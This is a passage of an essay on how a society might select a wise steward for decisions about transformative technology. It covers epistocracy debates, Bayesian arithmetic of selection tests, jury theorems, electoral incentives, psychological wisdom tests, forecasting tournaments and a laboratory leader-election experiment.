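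John Stuart Mill wanted to give wise people more influence without giving them sole power. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he proposed giving nearly every adult a vote and educated people more than one. In an 1859 pamphlet, he had suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer or a doctor. He argued that everyone deserves a voice in what concerns them, but that when people in a shared undertaking disagree, the better judge's opinion should count for more. He also wanted to limit the extra votes so that the educated could never outvote everyone else and pass laws for their own benefit.

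Most of this is hard to object to in the block of flats, where few people would mind if the engineer's opinion about the roof counted for more. But Mill's scheme works only if a person's occupation shows how good their political judgement is. It would give a lawyer five times as much say as a miner on a law about safety in coal mines, even if the lawyer had never been down one. Occupation is an even poorer guide to concern for other people, which wisdom also requires.

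Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that nobody should go to prison because a jury ignored the evidence or hated the defendant's religion. The state also enforces voters' decisions on other people, so he thinks everyone has a right not to be subject to incompetent voters either. His competence principle holds that it is presumably unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through decisions that an incompetent body makes, or that any body makes incompetently or in bad faith. He says this doesn't rely on Estlund's third claim, because the principle denies power to the incompetent but doesn't give anyone a right to power for being competent.

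To get from there to epistocracy, Brennan needs two more premises: that real electorates are often incompetent, and that something else would work better. He suggests, among other arrangements, an exam for voters. Plenty of evidence shows that many voters know little about politics. The case that an exam would improve matters is much weaker, because somebody has to write it, and a party in power would want questions its own supporters could answer. Southern US states used literacy tests for decades to stop black citizens from voting. Brennan replies that democracy is abused too, and that it is fair to compare only realistic versions of both systems.

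His principle may be too strict for civilisational decisions. If, as Dahl thought, nobody has a record that shows competence at decisions of this size, the principle seems to rule out the steward as well as the voters. It would give a society a reason to avoid such decisions where it can, but no way to choose who should make one that it can't avoid.

Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that large, inclusive groups usually judge better than small groups of the most able people, because people who think differently get stuck at different points. One of her illustrations is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade, and another notices the marks that spectacles leave on a witness's nose. In the flats, the engineer may know most about roofs, but the top-floor tenant knows that the leak appears only when the wind is from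 the east.

Landemore relies partly on the jury theorem, a result about majority votes, and partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has disputed whether their theorem is about diversity at all. Even if it is, it applies only when all the members are fairly capable and recognise a better solution when someone shows it to them. The last condition is the hardest to meet here. The tenants will all see whether the ceiling is dry, but Ruth's islanders might never agree on which plan for the rabbits was better.

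### Deciding for people who come later

Even the most inclusive assembly leaves out everyone who isn't alive yet. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) the writer C. S. Lewis argued that this changes what power over nature really is. People talk as if humanity as a whole had gained the power to fly or to broadcast, but particular people own the aircraft and the transmitters and can refuse to share them or use them against others. Contraception gives the living power over the unborn, since it lets them decide who will exist. In outline, his argument continues like this:

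1. Every generation has some power over those that follow, because it shapes the world and the education they receive.
2. As science advances, one generation will eventually become able to make its descendants into whatever it pleases.
3. Later generations will have better machines but less power, because that generation will have settled in advance how they use them.
4. Within that generation, a small group of planners will hold the power. Lewis calls them the Conditioners.
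5. The Conditioners will be choosing what people value, so they will have stepped outside the values they inherited, and only their own impulses will be left to guide them.

If Lewis is right, no election could settle whether even a very wise steward has authority over later generations, because they can't vote for her or refuse her. Their gratitude wouldn't settle it either, because she would have helped to decide what they were grateful for.

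The best reply is that no generation can avoid shaping the next one. Parents choose a child's language, school and often religion long before the child can agree, and a society that refuses a technology is also choosing for its descendants. Some of this shaping gives later people more power. A mother who teaches her daughter to read shapes her mind, but also gives her the means to find out that her mother was wrong. The objectionable kind of shaping seems to be the kind people can't later undo, and a powerful generation can avoid it.

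Lewis anticipated part of this reply. He thought older teachers passed on values they also considered binding on themselves, as grown birds teach young birds to fly, whereas the Conditioners would invent values for others. But his fifth step is doubtful, because someone can plan for later generations and still hold ordinary beliefs about honesty and cruelty. The reply is also more convincing about the earlier steps if the planners leave their descendants able to change course. For a steward, that would mean giving later people the power to reverse her decisions, including those she was most certain about, but some decisions can't be made reversible.

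## The arithmetic of selecting for a rare quality

When nobody can reverse a decision, it matters a great deal who makes it and how a society finds that person. Probability theory can show how accurate the search would have to be. The figures below are illustrations, because nobody knows how many people are wise enough or how well a test could find them.

### A good test for a rare quality

Suppose 1 adult in 1,000 is wise enough to be a steward, and a country tests all of its million adults. The test passes 90 per cent of the wise and only 1 per cent of everyone else. So 900 of the 1,000 wise people pass, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 others. Only about 8 per cent of the 10,890 people who pass are wise enough.

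Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

share of passers who are wise = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (0.001), s is the share of wise people who pass (0.9), and f is the share of everyone else who pass (0.01). Only 8 per cent of those who pass are wise, mostly because of f. Catching every wise person would raise that figure only to 9 per cent, whereas reducing f to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 47.

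If a test catches 90 per cent of wise people, someone who passes is not necessarily 90 per cent likely to be wise. The two probabilities are easy to confuse, and according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) noticed their fellow psychologists confusing them in diagnoses, in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*.

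If the country appoints someone at random from those who pass, it is about 11 times as likely to get an unwise steward as a wise one. So the appointment makes sense only if a wise steward would improve on the alternative by more than 11 times as much as an unwise one would worsen it. This condition is hard to meet if the alternative is an ordinary government that copes imperfectly, and much easier to meet if the alternative is an uncontrolled race that an unwise steward could hardly make worse.

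Testing the 10,890 people again helps a lot if the second test's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. It would pass 810 of the 900 wise people and about 100 of the 9,990 others, so 89 per cent of those who passed both tests would be wise. But if half of the 9,990 passed the first test because they are fluent and sure of themselves, and the second test rewards those qualities too, about 5,000 of them would pass again. Only 14 per cent of those who passed both tests would then be wise.

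### Choosing the top scorer

Wisdom probably comes in degrees, so a society might do better to rank people than to pass or fail them. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a validity of 0.42, roughly what researchers have found for well-run job interviews, and the country appoints the top scorer. Assume that wisdom and test scores both follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that describes adult height, and that average wisdom rises in a straight line with test score. Statisticians usually measure distance from the average in standard deviations. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average, and about 1 in 44 is more than two above it.

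On average, the highest of 1,000 scores is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best estimate of the winner's true wisdom is that score multiplied by the validity, r:

expected true wisdom = r × score = 0.42 × 3.24 ≈ 1.4

The winner is therefore probably wiser than about nine people in ten, but much less exceptional than the score suggests. The top score among 1,000 people usually reflects some wisdom and a lot of luck, and the luck won't carry over to the job.

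The winner's true wisdom varies around the estimate of 1.36, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or about 0.91. Someone in the true top 1 in 1,000 is at least 3.09 standard deviations above average. To be in that group, the winner would have to exceed the estimate by (3.09 − 1.36) ÷ 0.91, or about 1.9 of these smaller standard deviations, and the chance of that is about 3 per cent. With a validity of 0.8, the expected true wisdom would be 2.6 and the chance about 20 per cent.

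The odds look much better if the job needs less wisdom:

| How wise the steward must be | Person drawn by lot | Top scorer, validity 0.42 | Top scorer, validity 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 16 per cent | 16% | 65% | over 99% |
| Top 2.3 per cent | 2.3% | 24% | 84% |
| Top 0.1 per cent | 0.1% | 3% | 20% |

So a mediocre test is well worth using if fairly good judgement is enough. But if Nielsen is right that a steward needs more wisdom as the technology confers more power, the bottom row matters most. Even those figures may be too high, because researchers measure validity on ordinary candidates, and nobody has checked that the linear relationship holds among the exceptionally wise.

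Testing more people is a poor substitute for a better test. With a validity of 0.42, the top scorer out of a million people would have an expected true wisdom about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. Combining several tests works better. Eight tests, each with a validity of 0.42, would have a combined validity of about 0.79 if their errors were unrelated. If the errors correlated at 0.5, perhaps because fluency raised scores on every test, the combined validity could not exceed about 0.55, however many tests were used.

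### Groups that share their mistakes

A group might avoid this problem, because nobody has to pick out its wisest member. Part of Landemore's case for large groups rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its conditions. Voters choose by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Under these conditions, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and their reliability approaches certainty as they grow.

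With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. The calculation adds up the chances that exactly 51 voters are right, exactly 52, and so on up to 101. For any number k, that chance is

C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101.

Seventeen of these voters would do about as well as one expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, so a society that couldn't tell who the expert was could rely on them instead. If it could identify the expert, adding ordinary voters could make its decisions less reliable. A panel of the expert and two of these voters would be right only 74 per cent of the time, because the two could outvote the expert.

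These results depend heavily on voters making their mistakes independently, and a secret ballot doesn't guarantee that. People who have never met can make the same mistake because they read the same reports or learned the same concepts. Suppose all 101 voters see the same evidence, which is sound three times in four and misleading the rest of the time. Each voter has a 70 per cent chance of being right when the evidence is sound and a 30 per cent chance when it is misleading. Each is still right 60 per cent of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). But the majority is nearly always right when the evidence is sound and nearly always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 75 per cent of the time instead of 98, and even a million voters would do no better.

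The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on who votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that moral facts could supply one, even if they came from a society's shared outlook, as long as they existed before the vote. It says the real difficulty in politics is often that the question is ambiguous. If some people vote for the steward who would do the most good and others for the one who would best satisfy the public's preferences, the result is poor evidence of which candidate would do either.

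Small panels of advisers have the same weakness as crowds. Suppose a council asks 12 equally good advisers to estimate how many jobs a technology will destroy, and takes the average. If any two advisers' errors correlate at 0.5, the average is only as precise as one from this many independent advisers:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

No number of such advisers would be worth more than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found more generally that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The council would do better to replace one of the 12 with an equally good adviser whose errors were unrelated to the others'. If it gave that adviser's estimate the proper weight, the panel would be worth about 2.8 independent advisers.

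### Candidates who adapt

Real candidates would try to influence the result, as people do in laboratory experiments when others are about to choose among them. Suppose those who want to run the country of a million take lessons in sounding humble and far-sighted, and the share of unwise people who pass rises from 1 to 5 per cent. The share of passers who are wise then falls from 8 per cent to less than 2. If the lessons helped unwise people pass as often as wise ones, the share would be 1 in 1,000, the same as with no test. The same test might have worked well in a psychologist's study, where nobody gained power by passing.

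Elections partly avoid this problem by testing people on the job, which is harder to fake than an exam. James Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) distinguishes two uses of a vote. Voters can select whoever seems likely to govern better, or they can sanction someone who has governed badly by removing them, which gives officials a reason to behave.

Choosing the best person for an office can conflict with deterring misconduct in it. If all politicians were equally good, voters would lose nothing by carrying out a threat to dismiss one. Because politicians differ, voters must also consider whether the replacement would be worse. Suppose a town promises to dismiss any mayor who takes a bribe. An able mayor takes a small one, and her only opponent is hopeless. On election day the town is better off keeping her, and she knew that when she took the money. In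 the model in *Corrupt Voting* (Levine, Weinschelbaum and Zurita, 2025), elections give no protection against corruption unless voters can commit in advance to a rule for removing people. A steward whom everyone thought uniquely wise would be especially hard to threaten, since any replacement would look worse.

Good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence of good character once re-election depends on it, because even a selfish official then has reason to behave well until the election. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters* shows that making voters better informed can leave them with less information for choosing good politicians, because politicians change their policies in response. Smart and Sturm (2013) argue that term limits can benefit voters even though the hope of re-election disciplines politicians, because an official with less to gain from another term has less reason to hide what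 she wants.

The best candidates may also never stand. Caselli and Morelli (2004), in *Bad politicians*, built a model in which people who would govern well also earn more outside politics. Suppose an able person earns £100,000 a year and a less able one £50,000. A year in office is worth £105,000 to either, counting prestige as well as pay, and a campaign costs £8,000. A person stands if

chance of winning × (value of office − private income) ≥ cost of campaigning

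The able person would gain only £5,000 from office, so she stays out even if she is certain to win. The less able person would gain £55,000, so he stands even if he has only a 15 per cent chance of winning. Voters could judge every candidate correctly and still have nobody good to vote for. Caselli and Morelli conclude that bad politicians win more because good candidates don't stand than because voters make mistakes.

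Making the office worth £120,000 would attract able people who had at least a 40 per cent chance of winning. It wouldn't drive out less able people who can fool the voters, because they have the same chance of winning and give up less to stand. Once the rewards are high enough to attract everyone who looks able, the share of winners who really are able equals the share of able people among all those who would pass the voters' inspection, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

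Control of a transformative technology would bring so much power and prestige that a shortage of candidates seems unlikely. Caselli and Morelli also apply their model to honesty, with more worrying implications here. Dishonest people gain more from office because they steal, and a more powerful office gives them more to steal.

In the model, bad government can also sustain itself. Able people get less prestige and achieve less when their colleagues are incompetent, so two countries with equally able populations can end up with very different politicians. Incompetent legislators may even keep the rewards of office low to discourage better rivals. Caselli and Morelli doubt that anyone could solve this by founding a "party of the competent". Most applicants would be poor candidates hoping for its endorsement, and the party would have to judge them before a campaign had revealed much about them.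 A body that certified wise stewards would have the same problem.

Some evidence suggests that rewards affect who stays in politics. Caselli and Morelli cite research that attributed more than a third of the retirements from the United States Congress in 1992 to a rule that made it the last year in which retiring members could keep their campaign funds. They warn that this estimate may be somewhat too high. They didn't test whether higher rewards produce better politicians, partly because prestige is so hard to measure.

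Their assumption about earnings also fits competence better than wisdom. An aunt whom everyone in the family asks for advice may never have earned much, so she might give up little by taking office. But if wise people care less about power and prestige, office is worth less to them, and by the same formula they would stay out. A society could approach people who hadn't applied, but it would have to recognise the wise ones without having seen them campaign.

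## Tests of wisdom and judgement

Psychologists have been trying to identify wise people through tests since the late 1970s. People taking these tests either think aloud about a hard problem or describe themselves. McGrath thought moral judgement had no equivalent of an eye exam, and these tests are the closest anyone has come to one.

### Marking an answer to a hard problem

The psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues designed the Berlin wisdom paradigm, in which an interviewer describes a difficult situation and the test-taker talks about what someone could consider and do. Glück and Weststrate, in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (2022), give the example of a 15-year-old girl who wants to leave home immediately. Another problem is about people who look back on their lives and realise they haven't achieved what they once wanted to.

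Trained raters then read a transcript of the answer and mark it from 1 to 7 on five criteria, with 7 for an answer very close to the ideal. In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) used the problem about looking back and published a model remark for each criterion. The last column below gives the correlation between different raters' marks.

| Criterion | A remark that earns a high mark | Agreement between raters |
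| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of facts about life | Old people often look back to find a pattern in their lives, and younger people have other reasons | 0.68 |
| Knowledge of what to do | They could look for what they did achieve, and ask why the rest didn't work out | 0.72 |
| Awareness of life stage and circumstances | A young person may have more chances to change their goals than an old one | 0.47 |
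| Acceptance that values differ | A goal that matters a lot to one person may mean nothing to their husband or wife | 0.61 |
| Awareness of uncertainty | It's hard to know how any of this advice would work out in a real case | 0.53 |

A man who said only that it's never too late to follow your dreams would probably score low on all five criteria, because he ignores how old the person he is advising is, what else they care about, and whether the dream is still possible. The student raters in this study often disagreed on individual criteria, but the sum of all ten ratings, two for each criterion, was more reliable.

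None of the criteria covers whether the speaker cares what happens to people. In the Austrian study, Berlin scores had essentially no correlation with self-reported empathy (−0.01). Both measures were imperfect, so the true correlation may be higher, but a capable tyrant could score well on a test like this, and a definition of wisdom ought to exclude such a person.

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, measures a narrower quality he calls wise reasoning, which consists of intellectual humility, taking other perspectives, expecting change and seeking compromise. Grossmann (2017), in *Wisdom in Context*, describes a problem from a newspaper advice column. A woman complains that her sister-in-law, Dawn, ordered a headstone for her dead parents without consulting her two brothers, and now wants them to pay their share. An interviewer asks what will happen next,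 why, and what should be done.

Someone who answers that the brothers owe nothing because Dawn never asked them may well be right, but would score low on wise reasoning. A higher-scoring answer might mention that Dawn has felt guilty for years, that the brothers could have agreed to something the letter leaves out, and that the family might settle on a smaller share. The score depends on how people reason, not on whether their answer is right. That is usually sensible, since nobody knows the right answer about the headstone. But this scoring could mislead on other questions, because a person who looked for a compromise between a slave and a slaveholder would score higher than one who simply sided with the slave.

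These tests seem to measure something besides intelligence. Grossmann cites a study in which standard measures of intelligence and personality explained only 14 per cent of the differences in wise thinking.

### Asking people how wise they are

Recording and scoring interviews is expensive, so many researchers use questionnaires. Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale has 39 statements covering how deeply people think, how honestly they examine themselves and how much they care about others. Respondents score higher if they agree with "I always try to look at all sides of a problem" and lower if they agree that almost everyone is either honest or crooked.

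Glück and colleagues point out that truly wise people are unlikely to call themselves wise, so they may score lower than people who flatter themselves. The researchers cite earlier work in which scores on Ardelt's scale correlated at 0.24 with a tendency to manage the impression one makes.

Brienza, Kung and colleagues, in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, tried to reduce bias in self-reports of wisdom by asking people about one recent conflict instead of their general character. Their Situated Wise Reasoning Scale has 21 items, such as whether people put themselves in the other person's shoes. In research with 4,463 participants, general questionnaires were vulnerable to self-deception and impression management, while scores on the new scale appeared unrelated to either. The scale is an improvement for research, but a candidate for office would easily see that they should claim to have considered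 the other person's perspective.

The Berlin test is harder to fake because test-takers don't know the criteria. In earlier work that Glück and colleagues cite, telling people to give a wise answer even made some of them do worse. But the criteria are published, so anyone can learn to end an answer by admitting that the advice might not work.

### Do the tests find the same people?

For a 2013 study, Glück and colleagues used newspapers and radio to ask people in the Austrian province of Carinthia to nominate anyone they knew who was particularly wise. They didn't accept self-nominations. Of the 82 nominees, 47 agreed to take part, and the researchers compared them with 123 other residents. Everyone completed Ardelt's scale, the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, which covers topics such as humour and painful experiences, and the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory, which covers inner peace and feeling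 part of something larger. To save money, the researchers marked the Berlin answers of only 47 of the other residents.

Most of the correlations between the four tests were weak, which suggests that the tests do not all measure the same quality. Berlin marks correlated with the three questionnaires at between 0.23 and 0.30, and Ardelt's scale correlated with the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale at 0.26. The self-transcendence questionnaire correlated more strongly with the other two questionnaires, at 0.50 and 0.58.

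If a country shortlisted the top tenth of scorers on one test, only about a fifth of them would also be in the top tenth on the other, with a correlation of 0.25 and normally distributed scores. If the tests were uncorrelated, the overlap would be a tenth. So whoever chose the test would have a large say in who became steward.

The nominees scored higher than the other residents on all four tests, but the groups overlapped a great deal. On the Berlin test, the nominees averaged 3.17 and the others 2.62. Given the spread of scores, a randomly chosen nominee would outscore a randomly chosen other resident about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The self-transcendence questionnaire separated the groups most clearly, at about 74 per cent.

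Education may explain part of the difference in Berlin marks. About 38 per cent of the nominees had a degree, compared with 13 per cent of the other residents. When the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary, the difference fell just short of statistical significance, although the differences on the questionnaires barely changed. The nominators may have partly been choosing friends who spoke well.

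The researchers had the impression that few people, even among the nominees, were impressively wise. So the study shows how the tests perform on fairly ordinary people, but provides much less evidence about whether the tests could identify someone exceptional.

The comparison also relies on the nominators, who differed in how well they knew their nominees. Researchers have no better check on the tests, because, as Glück and Weststrate acknowledge, no external criterion exists for deciding who is wise. This makes it hard to say which test is best. Glück, in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (2020), suspects that researchers would need a lot of wisdom themselves to recognize a wise solution to a complex problem. Socrates similarly argued that telling a doctor from a quack requires knowledge of medicine.

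### Whom people regard as wise

People in different countries seem to agree about what a wise person is like. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, had participants rate themselves and other kinds of people on 19 characteristics and on wisdom. Two broad qualities underlay the ratings in every region: reflectiveness and awareness of other people's feelings and points of view. Participants rated people who had both as the wisest.

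Conservatives and liberals may both want somebody thoughtful and considerate, which offers some hope to a society that needs a method both will accept. But they could still disagree about which real people fit that description, and their agreement on it doesn't show that people who fit it make better decisions.

Age is a poor indicator of wisdom, although it is also part of the popular picture of a wise person. Glück and Weststrate list studies in which wisdom rose with age, fell with age, peaked in middle age, dipped in middle age, or was unrelated to age. In the Austrian study, the top quarter of scorers on each of the four tests were no older than the other participants, and on Ardelt's scale they were younger.

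### The same person on another day

A steward would have to keep reasoning wisely long after taking a test. *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges* (Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen, 2016) used diaries to study how consistently people do this. Each day for nine days, 152 adults in Germany recalled something bad that had happened the day before, usually an argument, and reported how they had thought about it (Jarrett, *Wisdom is more of a state than a trait*, 2016). Some people reasoned more wisely than others on average, but these differences were smaller than how much a typical person varied from one situation to the next. People also reasoned more wisely when others were present than when they were alone.

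According to Jarrett, the researchers concluded that it would take at least nine occasions to measure how wise somebody generally is. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose lasting differences between people account for 40 per cent of the variation in scores on any one day, and the situation accounts for the rest. If each person's score is an average over k days, the share of the variation that reflects lasting differences is

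k × 0.4 ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × 0.4)

This figure is 40 per cent for one day and about 86 per cent for nine days. If a committee interviewed each candidate only once, its results would mostly reflect the sort of day each candidate was having.

Scores also drift over longer periods. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) report that people's scores on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale correlated at 0.48 with their scores two years later. Someone who scored in the top 2.3 per cent would on average be in about the top sixth by then. Part of that fall comes from people describing a different conflict the second time, so it doesn't prove they became less wise.

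The diary study was limited because its participants were 27 on average, judged their own reasoning, and mostly described quarrels. An experienced judge who follows a fixed routine in court may be much steadier. That would fit the view, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as a new development, that wisdom may belong partly to people's surroundings. If so, making an official listen to opponents before deciding might do more good than a better test of the official.

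### Other people's problems and one's own

People also reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named this effect after the biblical king who advised others well but managed his own life badly. They asked half of 104 students in romantic relationships to imagine that their partner had slept with one of their close friends, and the other half to imagine that the same thing had happened to their best friend. The students then rated how much they wanted more information, looked for a compromise and considered the other people involved. They also listed the ways things might turn out. Those thinking about their best friend's situation scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher than those thinking about their own.

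In a second experiment, with 120 students, some of those imagining their own betrayal had to think about it using their own name and "he" or "she" instead of "I". They reasoned about as wisely as students who were thinking about a friend. A third experiment found a similar gap between reasoning about oneself and reasoning about a friend in both age groups it tested, 20 to 40 and 60 to 80, so experience didn't seem to remove it.

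Later research suggests a smaller effect. In *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023) combined 20 samples from six publications and found an average gap of 0.32 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42). At that size, a person considering someone else's conflict would outscore a person considering their own about 59 per cent of the time. The gap averaged 0.48 in samples of fewer than 100 people and 0.22 in larger ones. This pattern can arise when small studies that find no effect go unpublished, and Lin and colleagues didn't test for that.

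In Cheng and colleagues' first study, Americans scored 3.74 out of 5 when thinking about a friend's conflict and 3.58 when thinking about their own. Chinese participants scored 3.97 and 3.92. The gap looks smaller in China, but it didn't differ significantly between the countries.

Even a modest effect matters for choosing a steward, because people usually earn a reputation for wisdom by advising others. An aunt who gives her family good advice about nursing homes may be unreasonable about leaving her own house. A steward deciding whether to admit a mistake, or whether to hand back an emergency power, is also deciding about her own future. The experiments didn't include such decisions, so applying their results to a steward is a guess, though a fairly natural one.

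Glück says that no research has put people in real difficult situations to see how wise they are. She has studied wisdom for more than twenty years and expects she could give a high-scoring answer to somebody else's problem. Yet she admits that she yells and slams doors, or at least wants to, in family conflicts and long meetings.

### Keeping score of forecasts

Forecasting avoids the main weakness of wisdom tests, because events eventually show who was right. Researchers usually mark forecasts with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

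Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An adviser who gives a ceasefire an 80 per cent chance of lasting until June scores 0.04 if it lasts and 0.64 if it breaks down. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25.

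The score rewards people for admitting how unsure they are, whereas a television debate might well reward them for claiming certainty. If the adviser thinks the chance is 70 per cent and says so, she can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). If she claims to be certain, she can expect a worse score of 0.30.

Between 2011 and 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers. After each year the project picked the most accurate 2 per cent and called them superforecasters.

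In any large group somebody will come top by luck, so the next year's results mattered more. If the winners had only been lucky, about 2 per cent of them would have finished in the top 2 per cent again. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70 per cent did. The project helped by putting its superforecasters into teams together, but luck can't explain a result like that. Superforecasters also tended to do well on intelligence tests and to change their minds readily when the evidence changed, a habit that resembles the humility in wise reasoning.

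This is much better evidence of lasting good judgement than any wisdom test has produced. But it mostly concerns questions whose answers were known within about a year, and civilisational decisions depend on what happens over decades.

Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders than for nuclear weapons. Expertise can therefore help with long-range forecasts on some subjects, but a society that used 25-year forecasts to choose its steward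 would have to wait 25 years to score them.

New technology poses a further difficulty because forecasters rely heavily on past events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about dangers to humanity over the coming century, and included some short-term questions to check their accuracy. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, by 2025. The experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' Brier score on that question was about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

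One bad miss is weak evidence, but when the institute checked the forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups, especially the superforecasters, had also underestimated AI's progress on other tests. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 was about 3 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.4 per cent. Short-term accuracy didn't help settle this disagreement, because the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried than the others.

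### What employers have learned

Employers have far more practice than anyone else at testing people for responsible jobs, and researchers have compared their tests with later performance in thousands of studies. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a widely used summary of this research in 1998. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many of the accepted estimates of how well these tests predict performance were too high.

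| Method | Validity in Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Validity in Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The dispute was about how to account for applicants who weren't hired. An employer sees how well its recruits perform but not how the rejected applicants would have done, and this usually makes a test look less useful than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between test scores and job performance upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had often adjusted it too far, particularly in studies that tested existing staff whom the employer hadn't chosen with that test.

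In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer marks the answers against a fixed standard. An unstructured interview is closer to an ordinary conversation, and its validity is less than half as high. Anyone who is sure they could recognise a wise person after an hour's conversation should therefore be less confident. Even the structured interview's validity of 0.42 is far too low to pick out one exceptional person with any confidence, as the example of the 1,000 candidates showed.

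These figures also depend on how performance is measured, and most studies use a supervisor's rating. A supervisor sees many people do similar work and soon finds out when it goes wrong. A steward would have no supervisor and few if any predecessors to be compared with.

### The missing validation

Nobody has validated a test of wisdom or judgement against decisions that affect a whole civilisation, because such decisions are too few and take too long to show their results. Grossmann's group has come somewhat closer than most by scoring how people reason about newspaper-style stories of conflict between groups in an unfamiliar country, but there are no outcomes to compare the scores with.

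Forecasting tournaments have produced results, but they measure only part of what a steward needs. Accurate forecasts also help people with bad aims, such as a general planning a coup who needs to know which regiments will stay loyal. If forecasting skill and concern for others are unrelated, nine out of ten people in the top tenth for forecasting will fall outside the top tenth for concern. The two may be related, but the tournaments weren't designed to measure aims or character.

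Tests can still help with narrower tasks, such as ruling people out, as armed forces try to do with those who handle nuclear weapons, and choosing government advisers. A government considering whether to spray particles into the atmosphere could ask superforecasters how next year's rainfall would change in each region, and score their forecasts a year later. It couldn't use those scores to decide whose harvests it has the right to put at risk.

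## Experiments on how groups choose leaders

Nobody can know how the loser of a real election would have governed, so it is hard to judge whether voters chose well. In a laboratory, experimenters can ask every candidate before the vote what they would do with power, and then compare the winners with the losers. Experimenters can also give candidates a reason to deceive, which people taking a psychologist's wisdom test rarely have.

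### An election with something to steal

Markussen and Tyran (2017), in *Choosing a Public-Spirited Leader*, held elections like this among 234 first-year economics students in Copenhagen. The students began with five rounds of a game in groups of three, which changed after every round. In each round, every student got 20 points and decided how many to put into a shared pot, which paid each member half of its total. A student's score was

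20 − own contribution + 0.5 × the group's total contributions

A player who gives away a point therefore loses half a point, while the group as a whole receives one and a half. If all three players give everything, each ends up with 30 points instead of 20, but a player would do even better by giving nothing while the other two give everything.

The students then learned that an election was coming, and played one more round knowing that voters might see how much they gave. They also took a test of 15 logic puzzles. The main version had 126 students in 42 new groups of three. Each student saw how much the other two had given and how many puzzles they had solved, then voted for one of them. In the other versions, either students voted without this information or a computer picked the leader at random.

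The leader received all 60 of the group's points. Putting them all into the pot left everybody with 30, while keeping them left the leader with 60 and the others with nothing. Every student had to commit to what they would do as leader before hearing who had won.

Forty-two per cent of the students would keep all the points if they became leader, and 18 per cent would share them all. On average, the students would share 36 per cent. If every group had elected its most generous member, leaders would have shared an average of 68 per cent.

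The voters sensibly favoured students who had given more in the observed round. About 74 per cent of the winners had given the most in their group, or tied for the most, and only three of the 42 had given the least. Puzzle scores made no clear difference to who won. But the winners turned out to be no more generous than the students they beat, and they differed from randomly chosen leaders by only 4.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

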